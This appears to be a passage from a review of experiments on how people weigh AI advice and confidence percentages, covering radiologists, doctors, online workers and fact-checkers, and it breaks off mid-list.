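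The AI's effect depended on how wrong it was. It reduced the radiologists' error by 0.7 points when its probability was within 20 points of the specialists' average, but increased their error by 17 points when it was more than 80 points off, which happened in only 371 of the readings. Radiologists evidently couldn't always recognise a bad prediction, even with the X-ray in front of them. Predictions that were too high also did more harm than predictions that were too low by the same amount. This would fit with correlation neglect, but Yu and colleagues warn against using these comparisons to draw conclusions about how radiologists think, because the AI's errors also vary with the type of patient.

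Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, analyzed the data on all 227 radiologists and reached a somewhat different conclusion. He compared each radiologist's accuracy with her average confidence, which is the probability she gave that her own yes-or-no answer was right. Among radiologists with similar gaps between the two, the less accurate ones gained more from the AI. Among equally accurate radiologists, those whose confidence was closer to their accuracy gained more, possibly because knowing how often they are wrong helps them decide when to rely on the AI.

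The effects are small, at 0.7 and 0.5 percentage points for a typical difference between radiologists (one standard deviation). The second effect is also fragile, as it was not statistically significant in the first or second design alone, or when Martin used a more common measure of calibration. He did not preregister the analysis, and he co-wrote the earlier study whose result he was testing on radiologists.

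His figures also show a slight average benefit, with accuracy rising from 90.1 to 90.6 percent with the AI. This doesn't contradict the original result, because he counted an estimate as correct if it was on the same side of 50 percent as the specialists' average. If an estimate for a healthy patient drops from 51 to 49 percent, it goes from wrong to right but is hardly any closer to the truth. Agarwal and colleagues measured how far each estimate was from the specialists' average, and found no average improvement across 13 of these 15 findings either.

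### Two years in a hospital

Each participant in the experiment made between 30 and 120 readings with the AI, which may be too few to learn how to use it. In a hospital, radiologists work with the same software for years. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced AI software for detecting pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. They read more than 100,000 scans over this period.

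At first, the radiologists rejected 30 percent of the AI's flags for clots. By the second year they rejected only 12 percent. Some radiologists still rejected about half of the flags, while others accepted nearly all of them.

Radiologists may therefore give the AI's evidence little weight partly because they are new to using it. But the hospital's software gave a verdict rather than a probability, and the radiologists weren't randomly assigned to use it. More agreement with the AI doesn't necessarily mean more accuracy either, since radiologists will reject fewer flags whether they have learnt to weigh its evidence or have stopped checking it. The number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled over the same period, which would give them a reason to check less. Patient mortality did not change.

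## How far does AI advice move people, and does their starting view matter?

The radiologists' low weight on the AI's evidence is an average, so it doesn't show whether someone who starts at 5 percent responds to advice in the same way as someone who starts at 50. To find out, researchers need pairs of estimates, one from before the advice and one from after, spread over the range from 0 to 100 percent. *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, the experiment with "over 21" and "under 21" verdicts, has 60,252 such pairs.

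### Guessing ages from photographs

The 377 participants, all living in the United States, each looked at 160 photographs of faces. Half of the people pictured were over 21. For each face, participants used a slider to estimate how likely the person was to be over 21. A pop-up then showed the AI's verdict, "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and they could adjust their estimate. The AI had calculated a probability, but the researchers showed participants only whether it was above or below 50 percent, so a face rated at 51 percent produced the same message as one rated at 99.

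The AI judged 76 percent of the faces correctly, and the participants alone judged 62 percent correctly. With the AI's advice, the participants reached 66 percent, and about nine in ten of them would have done better by following it every time.

People changed their estimates most when the AI's verdict contradicted a strong view, and hardly at all when it confirmed one. Participants who were at least 90 percent sure that someone was over 21 changed their estimates by less than 1 point on average after learning that the AI agreed. Those who had put the chance at 10 percent or less raised their average estimate from 2.5 to 31.8 percent after an "over 21" verdict. People who leaned only slightly against the AI, with estimates between 40 and 50 percent, moved by about 8 points.

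Bayes' rule gives nearly the opposite pattern. The AI classified 70 percent of the under-21s and 17.5 percent of the over-21s as "under 21", so an "under 21" verdict had a likelihood ratio of 4. That verdict should raise a 5 percent estimate that someone is under 21 to about 17 percent, a rise of 12 points, and a 50 percent estimate to 80 percent, a rise of 30 points. Participants who had put the chance at 2.4 percent raised it to 22.4 percent after the verdict, more than the 9 percent Bayes' rule gives. Those who started between 40 and 50 percent again moved by about 8 points, whereas Bayes' rule would raise an estimate of 45 percent to 77 percent.

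This comparison treats the AI's evidence as independent of the participant's, but both come from the same photograph. If the evidence overlaps enough, a small move from 45 percent could be correct. The large moves away from near-certainty are harder to defend. A move from 2.5 to 31.8 percent would be justified only if the "over 21" verdict had a likelihood ratio of about 18, but its ratio across all the faces was 2.75.

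Participants who were nearly certain were probably overconfident, though. People who misjudge 38 percent of faces should rarely be sure enough to rate one at 2 percent. The researchers calculated that participants had the most to gain from changing their minds when the AI contradicted an extreme view, so some of the large shifts may have been sensible corrections of overconfident first answers.

The averages also differ from most individual answers. Participants left their estimate unchanged in 79 percent of cases, and 32 of the 377 never changed one. When they did change an estimate, they moved about 33 points towards the AI on average. So the 8-point average in the middle of the scale probably combines people who didn't move with people who moved a lot.

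### Three rules for changing one's mind

The researchers compared three rules for describing these changes. One was a weighted version of Bayes' rule, which is the equation from the radiology study plus a lean towards one of the two answers. In the best fit, the AI's evidence had a weight of 0.51 and the participant's own view had a weight of 0.78, so these people also gave the AI too little weight relative to themselves.

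Under the contraction rule, each verdict stands for one typical probability, and people move a fixed share of the way from their starting estimate towards it. In the best fit, "over 21" stood for 85 percent, and people moved 30 percent of the way to that figure, wherever they started.

Under inertial updating, people change their view only if it doesn't already agree with the verdict. Someone at 60 percent already thinks "over 21" is more likely, so she stays at 60. Someone at 5 percent moves part of the way to 50 percent, the nearest view that agrees with the verdict. In the best fit of this model, people moved 56 percent of the way. In a more flexible version, "more likely over 21" can require a probability higher than 50 percent. The best fit of that version put the threshold at 68 percent and had people moving 41 percent of the way to it.

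The table applies the fitted rules to three people who receive an "over 21" verdict. It shows how many percentage points each would move.

| Rule | Starts at 5% | Starts at 45% | Starts at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule, independent evidence | +8 | +24 | +3 |
| Weighted Bayes' rule | +11 | +17 | 0 |
| Contraction | +24 | +12 | −3 |
| Inertial, threshold of 50% | +25 | +3 | 0 |
| Inertial, fitted threshold | +26 | +9 | 0 |
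| Participants with similar starting views | +29 | +8 | Less than 1 |

The weighted version of Bayes' rule captured 42 percent of the predictable variation in people's final estimates. The contraction rule and the simpler inertial rule each captured about 91 percent, and the flexible inertial rule captured 95 percent. The 91 percent is more impressive for the simpler inertial rule, which has one adjustable number, than for the contraction rule, which has four. The contraction rule also predicts that a person who is 95 percent sure becomes less sure when the AI agrees with her, but hardly anyone in the experiment moved away from the AI's verdict.

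The ranking stayed the same when the researchers let weighted Bayes treat answers of exactly 0 or 100 percent as less extreme than stated, so the few people who gave those answers do not explain why it ranked lower. But no rule fits everyone, and weighted Bayes described about a third of participants better than flexible inertia did.

Half of the participants learned at the start that the AI was right about 76 percent of the time, and with each verdict they saw a reminder of how often it recognised people over and under 21. This information had almost no effect on how far people moved or how accurate they became. One likely reason is that the other participants had already guessed the AI's accuracy well. Asked afterwards how often the AI had been right, people with the information said 68 percent on average and people without it said 67.

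People who thought the AI was more accurate gave its verdicts more weight than others did. Telling people a system's accuracy might therefore have more effect when they have badly misjudged it.

### Doctors, a new tool and a familiar test

Unlike people who judge strangers' ages, doctors have professional expertise to defend. In *AI adoption by human experts*, Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) gave 372 primary-care doctors in Denmark written descriptions of patients who might have a urinary tract infection. Each doctor estimated the chance of infection, saw a positive or negative test result, and estimated it again. The researchers randomly assigned doctors to receive results from either a hypothetical AI tool that used the patient's medical records or a dipstick, a common urine test.

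The researchers told both groups that a result would be positive for 80 percent of patients with an infection and 40 percent of those without one. The AI's and the dipstick's results were therefore equally informative and should have moved the doctors equally far. The dipstick moved them 18.5 points on average, and the AI moved them 7.6 points (41 percent) less.

Much of the difference came from doctors who largely ignored the AI. About a third of those who saw its results changed their estimates by less than 3 points in most cases, compared with 7 percent of those who saw dipstick results. These doctors tended to write that they distrusted the tool or couldn't see how it reached its results, and they worked in clinics that used less technology. Their prescribing records were similar to the other doctors'. Doctors who used the AI were more likely to write that it drew on more data than they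 had. None of the doctors mentioned legal liability.

The doctors also missed that the AI's negative results were stronger evidence than its positive ones. At these accuracy figures, a positive result doubles the odds of infection, while a negative one divides them by three. A doctor who starts at 50 percent should move to 67 percent after a positive result and 25 percent after a negative one. By the estimated weights, the average doctor moved to 65 percent after a positive result but only to 35 percent after a negative one, as if the two were equally strong. With the dipstick, doctors' estimates were close to correct after both positive and negative results.

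This mistake remained after the researchers excluded doctors who ignored the AI. Huang and colleagues think training explains it, because medical students learn that a negative result on this dipstick helps rule out an infection, but learn no such rule for the AI. The mistake also affected treatment, as doctors were 38 percent less likely to drop a planned antibiotic after a negative AI result than after a negative dipstick.

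In a later part of the experiment, every doctor saw an AI result and a dipstick result that agreed. The researchers told one group, with a reminder on every screen, that the AI had already used the dipstick, and told the other group that it had not. Doctors in the first group should have moved about 7 points less than the others, because the dipstick added little or nothing to the AI's result, but they moved just as far. In comparable cases, doctors prescribed antibiotics nearly twice as often when a redundant positive dipstick accompanied the positive AI result. These doctors counted the dipstick twice even though they had been told about the overlap, which the radiologists had to work out for themselves.

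The 41 percent gap is weaker evidence of distrust in AI itself, because the doctors were comparing a tool they had never used with a test they had used for years. A new laboratory test with the same accuracy might have influenced them no more than the AI did.

### A quarter of the weight

Chatbot users can gain a lot from advice even when they underweight it. Kong and colleagues analysed 2,199 answers from 315 of the 643 online workers in the ChatBench study, which used multiple-choice questions about mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. These 315 workers chose an answer and stated their confidence in it, saw a reply from GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b, and then gave a final answer. Their accuracy rose from 61 to 82 percent, yet Kong and colleagues estimate that they gave the AI's evidence only 0.285 of the weight it deserved (95 percent confidence interval 0.25 to 0.32).

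The weight a worker gives to the AI's answer and to their own judgement can't be measured from a single answer. Kong and colleagues converted each worker's stated confidence into log odds, and did the same with the share of up to 50 attempts in which the AI got that question right. They then estimated how strongly each measure predicted the worker's final answer.

A low weight on the AI could mean that workers distrusted it, or that they rightly discounted evidence they already had. Kong and colleagues separated these explanations by comparing the two AIs. Llama's evidence overlapped more with the workers' own (0.13, against 0.07 for GPT-4o), so workers who allowed for overlap would adjust their weights to each AI instead of treating both alike. The 0.285 is the part of the underweighting that overlap can't explain. Each worker used only one of the AIs, so the method assumes that the two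 randomly formed groups behaved the same way. A second method, which measured the overlap directly, gave 0.25. It is much less certain whether workers allowed for overlap, because there was so little of it.

People can gain this much from advice they underweight, as a simplified question with two possible answers shows. Suppose the AI gets the question right 95 percent of the time, which is log odds of 2.94. A worker who gives its advice 0.285 of full weight treats it as log odds of 0.84. If she is 60 percent sure of the other answer, her own log odds are 0.41, so she switches. If she is 80 percent sure, they are 1.39 and she keeps her answer, although the AI's answer is about 82 percent likely to be right when both views get full weight. Underweighting only changes the outcome for people who are fairly confident and wrong, and many of the workers were unsure.

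The workers gave the advice too little weight partly because they lacked information, not only because they distrusted it. They saw a chatbot's reply without the 95 percent figure, and that reply may read much the same whether the model gets the question right every time or half the time.

Kong and colleagues' own simulation supports the same conclusion. They wrote a rule that chose between the worker's answer and the AI's, using the worker's stated confidence and the AI's record on the question. With GPT-4o, the rule chose the AI's answer in 92 percent of disagreements, while the workers had done so in 70 percent, and it raised accuracy from 85.1 to 87.7 percent. With Llama, the rule was 1.4 points less accurate than the workers, who could read the reply and judge its reasoning. A calibrated percentage beside each reply would give people the information they lacked, but this experiment can't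 show whether they would use it.

### Holding on to one's own opinion

Long before chatbots, psychologists such as Yaniv and Kleinberger found that people discount advice in favour of their own opinion. In the standard experiment, which Sniezek and Buckley introduced in 1995, a person estimates a quantity such as a distance or someone's age, sees an adviser's estimate, and then gives a final one. People usually stay closer to their first estimate than they should. They know the reasons for their own opinion but often can't see the adviser's, a problem many of the Danish doctors also complained of.

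Confidence in the first opinion probably strengthens this tendency. In *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating*, Chan, Charness and colleagues (2024) showed 118 people at a Californian university grids of 100 black and white squares. White squares stood for successful projects and black ones for failures. The computer picked a square at random, and participants estimated the chance that it was white. They then saw the result of a "computer test", which was right either 60 or 80 percent of the time, and estimated the chance again.

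Participants saw the grid for a quarter of a second in one set of trials and for 30 seconds, long enough to count the squares, in another. After the longer look, they were more confident in their first estimates. They gave those estimates more weight (0.88, up from 0.76) and the test less (0.24, down from 0.35). About a third never changed an estimate in the 30-second trials.

The test was equally informative in both sets, so its weight should not have changed. More surprisingly, uncertainty about the first estimate shouldn't have mattered either. Suppose the doctor finds it equally plausible that patients like hers have a 20 or a 40 percent chance of pneumonia, so her estimate is 30 percent. A positive result from a test that is right 80 percent of the time would raise 20 percent to 50, and 40 percent to 73. It would also make the 40 percent starting figure more plausible than the 20 percent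 one, because positive results are more common where more patients are sick. Weighting the updated chances accordingly, 42 percent for the lower and 58 percent for the higher, gives an average of 63 percent, the same as updating from 30 percent directly.

When Chan and colleagues asked participants, however, 82 percent agreed that the more confident they were in their first estimate, the less they should respond to the test. Outside the laboratory, that is often reasonable. A doctor may be confident because she has already seen much of what the AI has seen, in which case its number should count for less. That reason didn't apply in this study, because the computer test was independent of anything participants could learn by counting squares. Everyone saw the flashed grids first, so practice or fatigue may have contributed to the difference.

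In the face experiment, too, participants who said they were more confident in their first estimates gave the AI less weight, though this is only a correlation. Chan and colleagues found that people moved about equally far wherever they started, which seems to conflict with the face experiment, but they averaged over results that agreed and disagreed with the person's view. In the face experiment, people with extreme views moved far when the AI disagreed with them and almost not at all when it agreed. Neither experiment found the largest moves near 50 percent, as Bayes' rule predicts for independent evidence.

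### When the advice is a percentage

The age-guessers and the Danish doctors received verdicts, and the ChatBench workers received written replies, but a few experiments have recorded people's estimates before and after seeing a numerical probability. Khanna (2025) registered one of them in January 2025, in *Belief Updating under AI Advice*, and its results are now out. Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, asked 257 Chinese medical students to choose among five drugs for each of 15 patients. The students divided 100 points among the drugs, saw advice from GPT-4o, and divided the points again. Some saw a single recommended drug, and others saw the AI's top two with percentages, such as 70 percent for one and 30 for the other. Half of each group also read an explanation.

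Without explanations, students gave the correct drug almost the same average score after a plain recommendation (68.1 points) as after percentages (67.7). Unlike the people in the other experiments, these students seem to have moved too far towards the AI. The AI was right 73 percent of the time, but students who read explanations moved as if it were right 88 percent of the time when its advice was correct and 79 percent when it was wrong. Explanations raised this implied accuracy by only about 4 percentage points, so students who didn't read them probably moved too far as well.

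When an AI that is right 73 percent of the time recommends one drug out of five, its recommendation is strong evidence. If its errors fall evenly on the other four drugs, the likelihood ratio is about 11, and a student who gave the recommended drug a 30 percent chance should move to 82 percent. Khanna and colleagues give the example of a student who moves from 30 to 85 percent, and state that she is treating the AI as about 85 percent accurate. By their own formula the figure is 77 percent, so she has overreacted only slightly. The formula also assumes that every recommendation is 73 percent reliable, whatever percentage the student saw, so it can't show whether students moved further when the AI displayed 90 percent than when it displayed 60 percent.

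The data from the radiologists are more informative on this point, because the AI's probabilities varied from case to case. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* re-analysed them and found what it calls suggestive evidence of the pattern from the face experiment. When the AI gave a probability above 66 percent or below 33 percent, radiologists changed their view more if they had started with an extreme view that the AI contradicted than if they had started in the middle.

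They also re-plotted data from Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022), who gave lay people numerical advice on four tasks and recorded their estimates before and after it. The advice was the same for everyone, but some participants believed it came from an AI and others believed it came from people. Both groups adjusted their estimates in much the same way. This suggests that people's reluctance to follow a percentage may have little to do with whether it comes from a machine, and it strengthens the suspicion that the Danish doctors were reacting partly to an unfamiliar tool.

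The tendency to favour one's own view, and the effect of being confident in it, should therefore carry over to percentages. People barely move when the AI agrees with them, but this is less likely to carry over, because a percentage makes it unclear what counts as agreement. Suppose the doctor is 95 percent sure of pneumonia. If the AI's verdict is "pneumonia", she will probably stay at 95 percent. If it shows 87 percent instead, the AI still rates pneumonia as likely, but less so than she does. Under both the contraction and inertial rules, she would move part of the way towards a precise number like this one, for example to 91 percent if she went halfway. But if the AI's evidence is independent of hers and its base rate is 50 percent, she should go up, to about 99 percent.

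## Does showing the percentage lead to better reliance and better decisions?

Following an AI more closely helps people only if they follow it most when it is right. A percentage ought to make this easier, since it marks the answers that are more likely to be wrong. To test this, researchers have to compare people who see the percentage with people who get the same advice without it.

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy made this comparison at IBM in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020). They asked 72 online workers to predict whether people in the 1994 American census earned more than $50,000 a year. For each person, the workers saw eight attributes, such as age, occupation and marital status, and how many out of ten people with each attribute earned more than that. After 20 practice cases with feedback, they did 40 more. In each case they made their own prediction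 and then chose between it and the AI's, earning 5 cents if they were right and losing 2 if they were wrong.

Half the workers also saw the AI's confidence, stated as how many times out of 10 it was right about similar people. This wording names the reference class, as Gigerenzer and colleagues recommend, and the researchers checked that the frequencies were accurate.

Workers who didn't see the AI's confidence chose its prediction about equally often at every confidence level. Workers who saw the confidence chose the prediction clearly more often than those who didn't when it was above 80 percent, and about as often when it was lower. The pattern was the same for workers who had to decide, without seeing the prediction, whether to hand a case to the AI. Another nine workers saw a chart in place of the confidence. It showed how much each fact had contributed to the prediction, and these workers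 followed the AI about equally often at every confidence level.

Workers who had the AI's help were more selective when they also saw its confidence, but they were not detectably more accurate. On their own, the workers were right 65 percent of the time, and the AI was right 75 percent of the time. With the AI's help, the workers did not beat the AI alone, even where its confidence was low.

The experiment could have missed a small gain. The 36 workers who saw the AI's confidence made 1,440 decisions, as did the 36 who didn't. Even if these decisions were independent, the margin of error on the difference in accuracy would be about 3 percentage points.

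### What people have to know that the AI does not

Zhang and colleagues think the workers had too little knowledge that the AI lacked. When the AI's confidence was high, the workers had usually reached the same answer already, so few predictions were left to change. When its confidence was low, the cases were hard for the workers too, and their answers were no better than the AI's.

The researchers had tried to give some workers an advantage by training a version of the AI that ignored marital status, the most important of the eight facts. These workers knew about the omission. But this version was still 83 percent accurate on a random sample of cases, compared with 84 percent for the full version, so the extra fact gave the workers little advantage.

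Suppose someone follows the AI when its confidence is high and uses her own judgement when its confidence is low. She will do better than the AI alone only if she is right more often than the AI in the low-confidence cases. The table gives invented accuracies for two such people, with the AI's confidence high in half of the cases.

| AI's confidence | AI | Person who knows what the AI knows | Person who knows other things |
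|---|---|---|---|
| High | 90% | 75% | 55% |
| Low | 60% | 55% | 75% |

As in the experiment, the AI is right 75 percent of the time overall and each person 65 percent. The person with the same information as the AI gets 90 percent of the AI's high-confidence cases right by following it and 55 percent of the rest right by herself. Her average is 72.5 percent, less than the 75 percent she would get by always following the AI. The person with different information averages 82.5 percent, which is better than either she or the AI could do alone.

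The condition is less strict for someone who can tell which of her own answers to trust. Suppose the person who is right in 55 percent of the unsure cases recognises something in one in five of them, is right in 75 percent of those, and guesses in the rest. Suppose also that the AI is right in 60 percent of the cases where she recognises something, as it is in the unsure cases overall. If she overrules the AI only when she recognises something, together they get 63 percent of the unsure cases right and 76.5 percent of all cases, which is still only 1.5 points better than the AI alone.

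When a question has two possible answers, the percentage doesn't change which one someone with no knowledge of her own should accept. The answer a calibrated AI rates more likely is always at least 50 percent likely to be right, so she should accept it at 55 percent just as she would at 95.

Pictures may be a better test than incomes, because people and software find different pictures hard. *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance* (Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers, 2023) reports an experiment in which 135 online workers each sorted 192 blurred images into 16 categories, such as "bear" and "bicycle". After answering, each worker saw advice from one of three classifiers and could change their answer. Some workers saw only the classifier's top choice, while others saw its confidence in every category, shown as darker or lighter shades of green.

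With the best classifier, which was more accurate than people, showing the confidence raised the odds of a correct final answer by 14 percent. If people were right 75 percent of the time without it, they would be right a little over 77 percent of the time with it. They also changed their answers less often, as one would expect if they were keeping correct answers when the AI was unsure. With the worst classifier, which was less accurate than people, showing the confidence cut the odds of a correct answer by 23 percent, equivalent to a fall from 75 percent to just under 70. This classifier's confidence was also the worst calibrated, and the researchers suspect that it misled people. With the middle classifier, showing the confidence had no significant effect on accuracy.

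These effects are less certain than they look. The shading showed the classifier's second and third choices as well as its confidence, and the extra choices alone could have helped or confused people. Each group had only 20 to 24 people. The analysis also apparently counted each person's 192 answers as independent, which would make the results seem more precise than they are.

### Do people reject confident accusations?

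Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, report what looks like the opposite of Zhang's result. Their 373 participants each read ten short accounts of events such as an operation or a car accident, and used a slider from certain lie to certain truth to judge whether the writer was lying. Each account came with the verdict of an invented AI, marked on an identical scale. One group was told that the AI was 54 percent accurate, and the other was told 89 percent.

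People's answers were further from the 89 percent AI's when it was more confident, although the researchers had expected them to be closer. On a scale from 0 (certainly a lie) to 100 (certainly the truth), their answers averaged 8 points above the AI's when it rated a statement slightly more likely to be a lie than the truth, and 26 points above when it was nearly certain of a lie. With the 54 percent AI, the gap grew from 6 points to 40. The gap grew less when the AI judged a statement to be true.

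Loconte and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that people overestimate how well they can spot lies, although in most research they do no better than chance. In this experiment, participants who thought they were better than the AI tended to move further from it, but the correlation was modest (0.34). The second draws on truth-default theory, which holds that people assume honesty unless something makes them suspicious. A confident accusation without reasons may not overcome that assumption, and people know that a false accusation can do harm.

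But the gap would have grown even if nobody had minded confident accusations. A participant who ignores the AI and always answers 50 is 5 points away when the AI's figure is 45, and 45 points away when it is 5. Anyone who moves only part of the way towards the AI's figure will show the same pattern. The ends of the scale also widen the gap, because when the AI's figure is 5, a careless answer can be 95 points too high but only 5 points too low. The slider also started in the middle, so people who barely moved it would stay furthest from the most confident verdicts.

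People's answers are a better test of whether they rejected confident verdicts. Adding the average gap to the midpoint of each range of AI verdicts gives the approximate average answer for that range.

| AI's verdict (0 = lie, 100 = truth) | People's answer, 54% AI | People's answer, 89% AI |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45 | 31 |
| 26 | 47 | 40 |
| 45 | 51 | 53 |
| 55 | 61 | 63 |
| 75 | 64 | 71 |
| 95 | 72 | 80 |

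As the AI's accusations became more confident, people's answers moved away from "truth", falling from 53 to 31 with the 89 percent AI and from 51 to 45 with the 54 percent AI. People were partly following the AI, not being put off by its confident accusations. In Zhang's experiment, too, people more often chose the AI's answer when it was confident.

People resisted accusations more than verdicts of truth. With the 89 percent AI, they stayed 26 points from a nearly certain accusation but only 15 from a nearly certain verdict of truth. The scale doesn't explain that difference, but a reluctance to call someone a liar could.

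People were probably also right to rely less on the less accurate AI. The researchers assigned its confidence at random, so when it labelled a statement a lie, it was right no more often at its highest confidence than at low confidence. Someone who can't detect lies should put the chance that a statement is true at 46 percent whenever an AI with 54 percent accuracy labels it a lie. Participants put it at 45 percent. They relied too little on the AI with 89 percent accuracy, putting the chance of truth at 31 percent when the same reasoning gives 11 percent.

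Because of that caution, people advised by the accurate AI did worse than the AI alone. The chance that a true statement got a higher number than a lie was 90 percent for the AI and 76 percent for the people. With the other AI, people did about as well as it did (57 and 54 percent). Since everyone saw the AI's confidence, the experiment can't show whether people would have done better or worse without seeing it.

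### Accept the answer or check it

Outside experiments, people often have options besides choosing between their own answer and the AI's, such as doing more research. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026) told 208 people to imagine that their job was to publish verdicts on whether claims were true. For each of eight claims, participants saw a language model's verdict and its certainty as a percentage, and could open the two documents it had used. They then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research. The study is also a chapter of a doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026).

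Participants used the AI's verdict 63 percent of the time when its certainty was above 50 percent, and 47 percent of the time when it was below. They also felt slightly more confident in their own decisions when the AI's certainty was high. There were only four claims at each certainty level, so part of the difference may come from the claims themselves.

The researchers chose claims so that the AI was right equally often at high and low certainty, which meant the number could not help participants decide which verdicts to accept. Participants still used 73 percent of the correct verdicts and only 36 percent of the wrong ones, probably because of the documents. They named the documents as a basis for 68 percent of their decisions and the certainty for 31 percent.

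Several participants who received no explanation with the verdict mentioned a rule of thumb, to be more sceptical when the number was low. A stricter rule, to distrust anything below 50 percent, would make sense for a question with two possible answers, where a calibrated 31 percent for "false" would mean that the claim is probably true. With more than two, an answer marked 40 percent could easily be the best one available. In the fact-checking study, one verdict read "False" with 31 percent certainty. The researchers had calculated this figure from how evenly the model spread its probability over three labels (true, false and not enough information). It was not the probability that the verdict was right, because the model's preferred label must have had a probability of at least 33 percent.

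The rule also doesn't account for how bad a mistake would be. If publishing a wrong verdict is ten times as bad as spending an hour on research that would settle the question, every verdict with more than a 10 percent chance of being wrong is worth checking. The threshold for skipping the check is then 90 percent confidence, and someone who stops checking at 51 percent will publish many errors.

When people can check answers, a calibrated percentage can improve their decisions even if they know nothing about the subject. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, of which 87 are correct. Half of the answers are marked 99 percent confident and half 75 percent, and a user has time to look up 50. If she picks them at random, she will catch half of the 13 errors on average, but if she looks up the ones marked 75 percent, she will catch 12 or 13. The fact-checking study couldn't detect a gain like this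 because its certainty figures were unrelated to whether the verdicts were right.

In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) compared informative confidence scores with random ones. 181 people took a multiple-choice exam with help from Mistral 7B, a small language model, and saw a confidence score with each of its answers. Each group of about 20 people saw scores from a different method. People shown scores from a model trained to predict its own errors agreed with the AI more often when the score was high, while those shown random scores mostly ignored them.

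Unlike the fact-checkers, the exam-takers learned after every question whether they had been right, so they could discover that the random numbers were useless. Better confidence scores made them more selective about when to rely on the AI but, as in Zhang's experiment, had little effect on average accuracy, though the weakest participants gained most. The researchers call these results preliminary.

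### Beliefs about the AI that people bring with them

Without a percentage beside each answer, people have to rely on a general idea of how good the AI is. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) studied how 240 American adults formed such an idea. The participants worked with one simulated assistant to find grammar mistakes, plan a day's trip and answer questions about pictures. The researchers set the assistant's accuracy at 30 percent for grammar, 60 percent for travel and 90 percent for pictures, and varied the order of the tasks.

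Each task had ten questions, and for each question participants chose whether to answer it themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the correct answer and the AI's answer, and estimated how likely the AI was to get the next question right.

Their estimates moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule requires. How far someone should move depends on how firmly she already holds her belief. Suppose she thinks the AI is right 70 percent of the time, and holds this belief as firmly as if she had already seen ten of its answers. After one wrong answer, she should lower her estimate to about 64 percent. If she moved only half as far, she would lower it to about 67 percent.

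The researchers measured how firm people's beliefs were by asking them, at the start of each task, what they would think after one right answer and after one wrong one. Such hypothetical answers are unreliable, and many failed the researchers' checks. Random errors in these answers would make people's updating look slower than it was, so the true rate may be above one half. But the estimate hardly changed when the researchers loosened the checks or replaced the unusable answers with standard values.

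Participants also carried their beliefs about how often the AI was right from one task to the next. For every 10 points higher their estimate was at the end of one task, they started the next about 3 points higher. Someone who finished the picture questions thinking the AI was right 90 percent of the time would start the travel task about 12 points higher than someone who finished another task with an estimate of 50 percent.

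Biswas and colleagues treat any such carry-over as irrational because the tasks are unrelated. This seems too strict. Participants knew the assistant was the same, and they could reasonably expect a system that does one thing well to be somewhat better at others. But that expectation was misleading here, and it can mislead users of real chatbots, whose accuracy also varies from task to task.

People handed more questions to the AI when they thought it was accurate, and fewer when they were confident in themselves. A calibrated percentage beside each answer could in principle save people from having to learn slowly how good the AI is at each task. But the assistant in this experiment gave no percentages, so it is still unclear whether people would accept a confidence of 87% on a picture question after watching the same AI get grammar questions wrong.

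### Better than the person, or better than both?

Whether an AI's help counts as a success depends partly on what the result is compared with. In the experiment with blurred images, people became more accurate on average after seeing the AI's advice, even when it came from the worst classifier, and whether or not its confidence was shown. It is much harder for a person and an AI together to be more accurate than the better of the two alone.

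*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pools the results of many experiments on human-AI teams. As Loconte and colleagues summarise it, working together tends to help when people are better than the AI at the task, and tends to do harm when the AI is better. The lie-detection results with the accurate AI fit this pattern.

Part of the pattern follows from using the better performer, whether the person or the AI, as the comparison. A person who ignores the AI completely will match the better performer if she is the more accurate of the two, but if she is right 65 percent of the time and the AI 75 percent, she will fall 10 percentage points short. Someone who follows the AI most of the time still loses accuracy when she overrules it without good reason.

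The meta-analysis doesn't imply that an AI should always decide alone when it is more accurate than a person. In the invented table, the person who has information the AI lacks is less accurate than the AI overall, but the two together do better than either alone.

Showing a percentage does not seem to increase people's general trust in an AI. In the survey experiment on chatbots, percentages led to slightly less trust than verbal labels did. There is stronger evidence that percentages affect reliance, since people in the income, exam and fact-checking studies all followed the AI more when its percentage was high. This is useful only if the percentage is informative, which it was not in the fact-checking study.

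The evidence for better decisions is much weaker. Zhang's experiment found no gain, the experiment with blurred images found a small gain and a somewhat larger loss, and the radiologists did worse when they saw an uncertain probability. None of these people could look anything up or order another test. They could see from a low percentage that an answer was doubtful, but they often had nothing better to replace it with.

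## Does the AI's confidence change people's confidence in themselves?

The doctor's own estimate of 30 percent is worth combining with the AI's 87 percent because it rests on evidence the AI may not have. After she has seen the AI's figure, she can't easily tell what she would have thought without it. Suppose a hospital asks for her estimate only at that point. If her evidence is independent of the AI's and the base rate is 50 percent, she should enter 74 percent, which already combines both estimates. Software that treated the 74 percent as a separate estimate and combined it with the AI's 87 percent would get 95 percent, because it would count the AI's evidence twice.

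The AI can also influence the doctor before she sees its output for a patient, by changing her self-confidence, which is the probability she gives to her own answer being right. If she thinks pneumonia is 30 percent likely, she is 70 percent confident that the patient doesn't have it. If working with a confident AI made her 80 percent confident in such answers, her prior probability of pneumonia would fall to 20 percent, although she had learnt nothing new about the patient. After seeing the AI's output, she would then think pneumonia was 63 percent likely instead of 74.

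### Picking up the AI's confidence

*As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) looked for this kind of influence in 270 American adults, who predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants answered 40 questions alone, 40 with an AI and then another 40 alone. They used a slider to give each answer and their confidence in it, from 51 to 100 percent. The AI was right on 32 of its 40 questions and its average confidence was 80.4 percent, so it was close to calibrated.

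The researchers compared three ways of making the decision:

- The AI advised, and the participant made the final decision.
- The AI and the participant were equals, and the more confident of the two decided.
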